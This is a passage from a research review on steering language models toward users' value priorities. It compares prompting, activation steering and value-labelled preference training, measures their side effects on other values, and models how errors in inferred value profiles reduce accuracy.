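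Changing the activations reduced this drift but often made the text incoherent. Another language model rated the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings of Qwen's replies in the conflict between self-direction and security when the user and the steering agreed. Without steering, the average was 83.5.

| Method | Steered towards self-direction | Steered towards security |
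|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| System prompt with reminders | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Changed activations | 87.7 | 25.0 |
| Changed activations, adaptive | 84.1 | 46.3 |

The low ratings come from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Both Llama models produced such replies when the researchers steered them towards universalism, even though the smaller one already had a clear bias towards it, so the problem was not limited to steering against a model's bias.

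The experiment is less informative about cases where a user has not said what they value, which is where a profile should be most useful, because the user in every steered conversation pushed for one of the two values. When the user and the steering favoured the same value, steering added little to the user's own influence on Qwen and the smaller Llama. There would have been more room for steering to have an effect if the user had said nothing about values.

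The measurements are also approximate. The probe's F1 score was only about 0.6, and the researchers did not check its estimates of the conversations against human judgement. Real people may be more persuasive or less consistent than the simulated user. The three assistants are fairly small by current standards, and larger models might follow instructions for longer.

### Effects on other values

Steering a model towards one value can change how it treats other values. Chen and Shen (2026) studied this in *Value Alignment Tax* with 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses the value. Models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −1 to 1 and called the change in the target value's score the gain. The table shows the gains when the intervention was to put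 eight examples in the prompt. A negative gain is a change in the wrong direction.

| Model | Promote security | Suppress power | Suppress hedonism | Suppress stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The same kind of prompt greatly reduced one model's support for hedonism but barely affected another's, so a developer who switches models would need to measure the effect again, even if the user's profile stayed the same.

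To measure side effects, Chen and Shen calculated the correlation between the changes in every pair of values. If the situations in which a model becomes more favourable to security are also those in which it becomes more favourable to conformity, the two are positively correlated. The overall "tax" is

tax = √(sum of squared correlations) / √(number of values)

With ten values, this score would be at least 1 if it counted each value's perfect correlation with itself. The reported scores for prompting are between 0.09 and 0.15, so the researchers presumably left those out. In that case, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. Chen and Shen conclude that alignment often makes values move together in a structured way. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the most connected values, but the overall scores suggest that prompting had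 a small effect.

The researchers also used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen to suppress power. About a third of the way through training, the gain reached 0.120, with a tax of 0.126. By the end, the gain had fallen slightly to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158. Further training had made the changes in different values more dependent on one another without suppressing power any further.

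Chen and Shen count every joint movement as a "tax", even when it does no harm. Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values will often move together. If Amber wants her agent to care more about security, she may be happy for it to care more about conformity too. To tell whether a side effect is bad for her, the agent needs to know her position on the other values as well as the one it is promoting.

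### Training on preferences labelled by value

Developers can also use value labels to choose training data. A single user is unlikely to supply thousands of comparisons between answers, but public collections already contain them. If developers label each comparison with the value that the better answer supports, they can train a model on the comparisons that match a user's priorities.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did the labelling and training with values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude rather than a user's values. For each of 49 values, they collected 4,000 comparisons in which one answer was clearly closer to the value, and used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of each of four models. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios that each forced a choice between two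 values.

Their measure of change compares how often a model acts on a value before training, a, and after it, a′:

change = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rises

change = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training on honesty raises the rate at which a model protects privacy from 60% to 70%, the change is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the rate has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead falls to 45%, the change is −0.15/0.6, or −0.25.

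Training on a value consistently moved the models towards that value, so the labels were useful for choosing data, but they barely helped predict the effects on other values. Liu and colleagues turned the written description of each value into a vector and checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.05. When they instead compared the models' activations in responses that supported each value with those in responses that opposed it, the correlation was 0.45. They thought the highest correlation possible with any similarity measure was about 0.89.

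An inferred value system consists of the kind of names and definitions that failed to predict these effects. A developer who trains an agent to put sustainability first therefore can't tell from the word "sustainability" what else will change. Comparing activations helps, but the correlation is only 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They considered a set more coherent when its values had more similar activations. To test each model, they inserted a reply that went against its values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on more coherent sets returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict how often models returned. If the result holds for individual users, it may be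 harder to train an agent to stay faithful to someone who cares about dissimilar values. However, the researchers drew the sets at random and did not model any real person.

### Supplied profiles and inferred ones

In these four experiments, the researchers chose the target values or took them from survey answers, rather than using a program to infer them from someone's writing. The results therefore show what an agent might do with a correct profile, and an inferred profile would add its own mistakes.

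Suppose an inferred profile is right about the relevant value with probability q, and the agent chooses the answer that fits its profile with probability f. If a wrong profile always favours the wrong one of two answers, the agent gives the right answer with probability

q × f + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

The second term covers cases in which the agent answers correctly because it fails to follow a wrong profile. With f at 0.75, roughly the best result with a full profile in EVALUESTEER, the agent answers correctly 75% of the time if the profile is perfect, but only 60% of the time if the profile is right 70% of the time. Raising f to 0.99 increases the 60% to only about 70%, so better steering can't make up for poor inference.

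The formula also assumes that an agent follows correct and incorrect profiles equally often. The conversations in *Model vs. User* suggest otherwise, since steering could strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than reverse them. Those models favoured self-direction over security. The model that Yun and colleagues used to infer values from chats also leaned towards self-direction, at the expense of tradition. These were different models, but an agent with both biases would be more likely to overestimate how much a cautious or traditional user values self-direction, and more likely to act on that mistaken profile than on a correct one.

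Yun and colleagues also came closest to comparing the two kinds of profile. They based answers on either chats or questionnaire scores, but their participants judged style as well as values. A better test would give the same agent a user's own ranking, an inferred ranking or no ranking. The agent would make decisions for the user over several weeks, and the user would judge them without knowing which ranking it had used.
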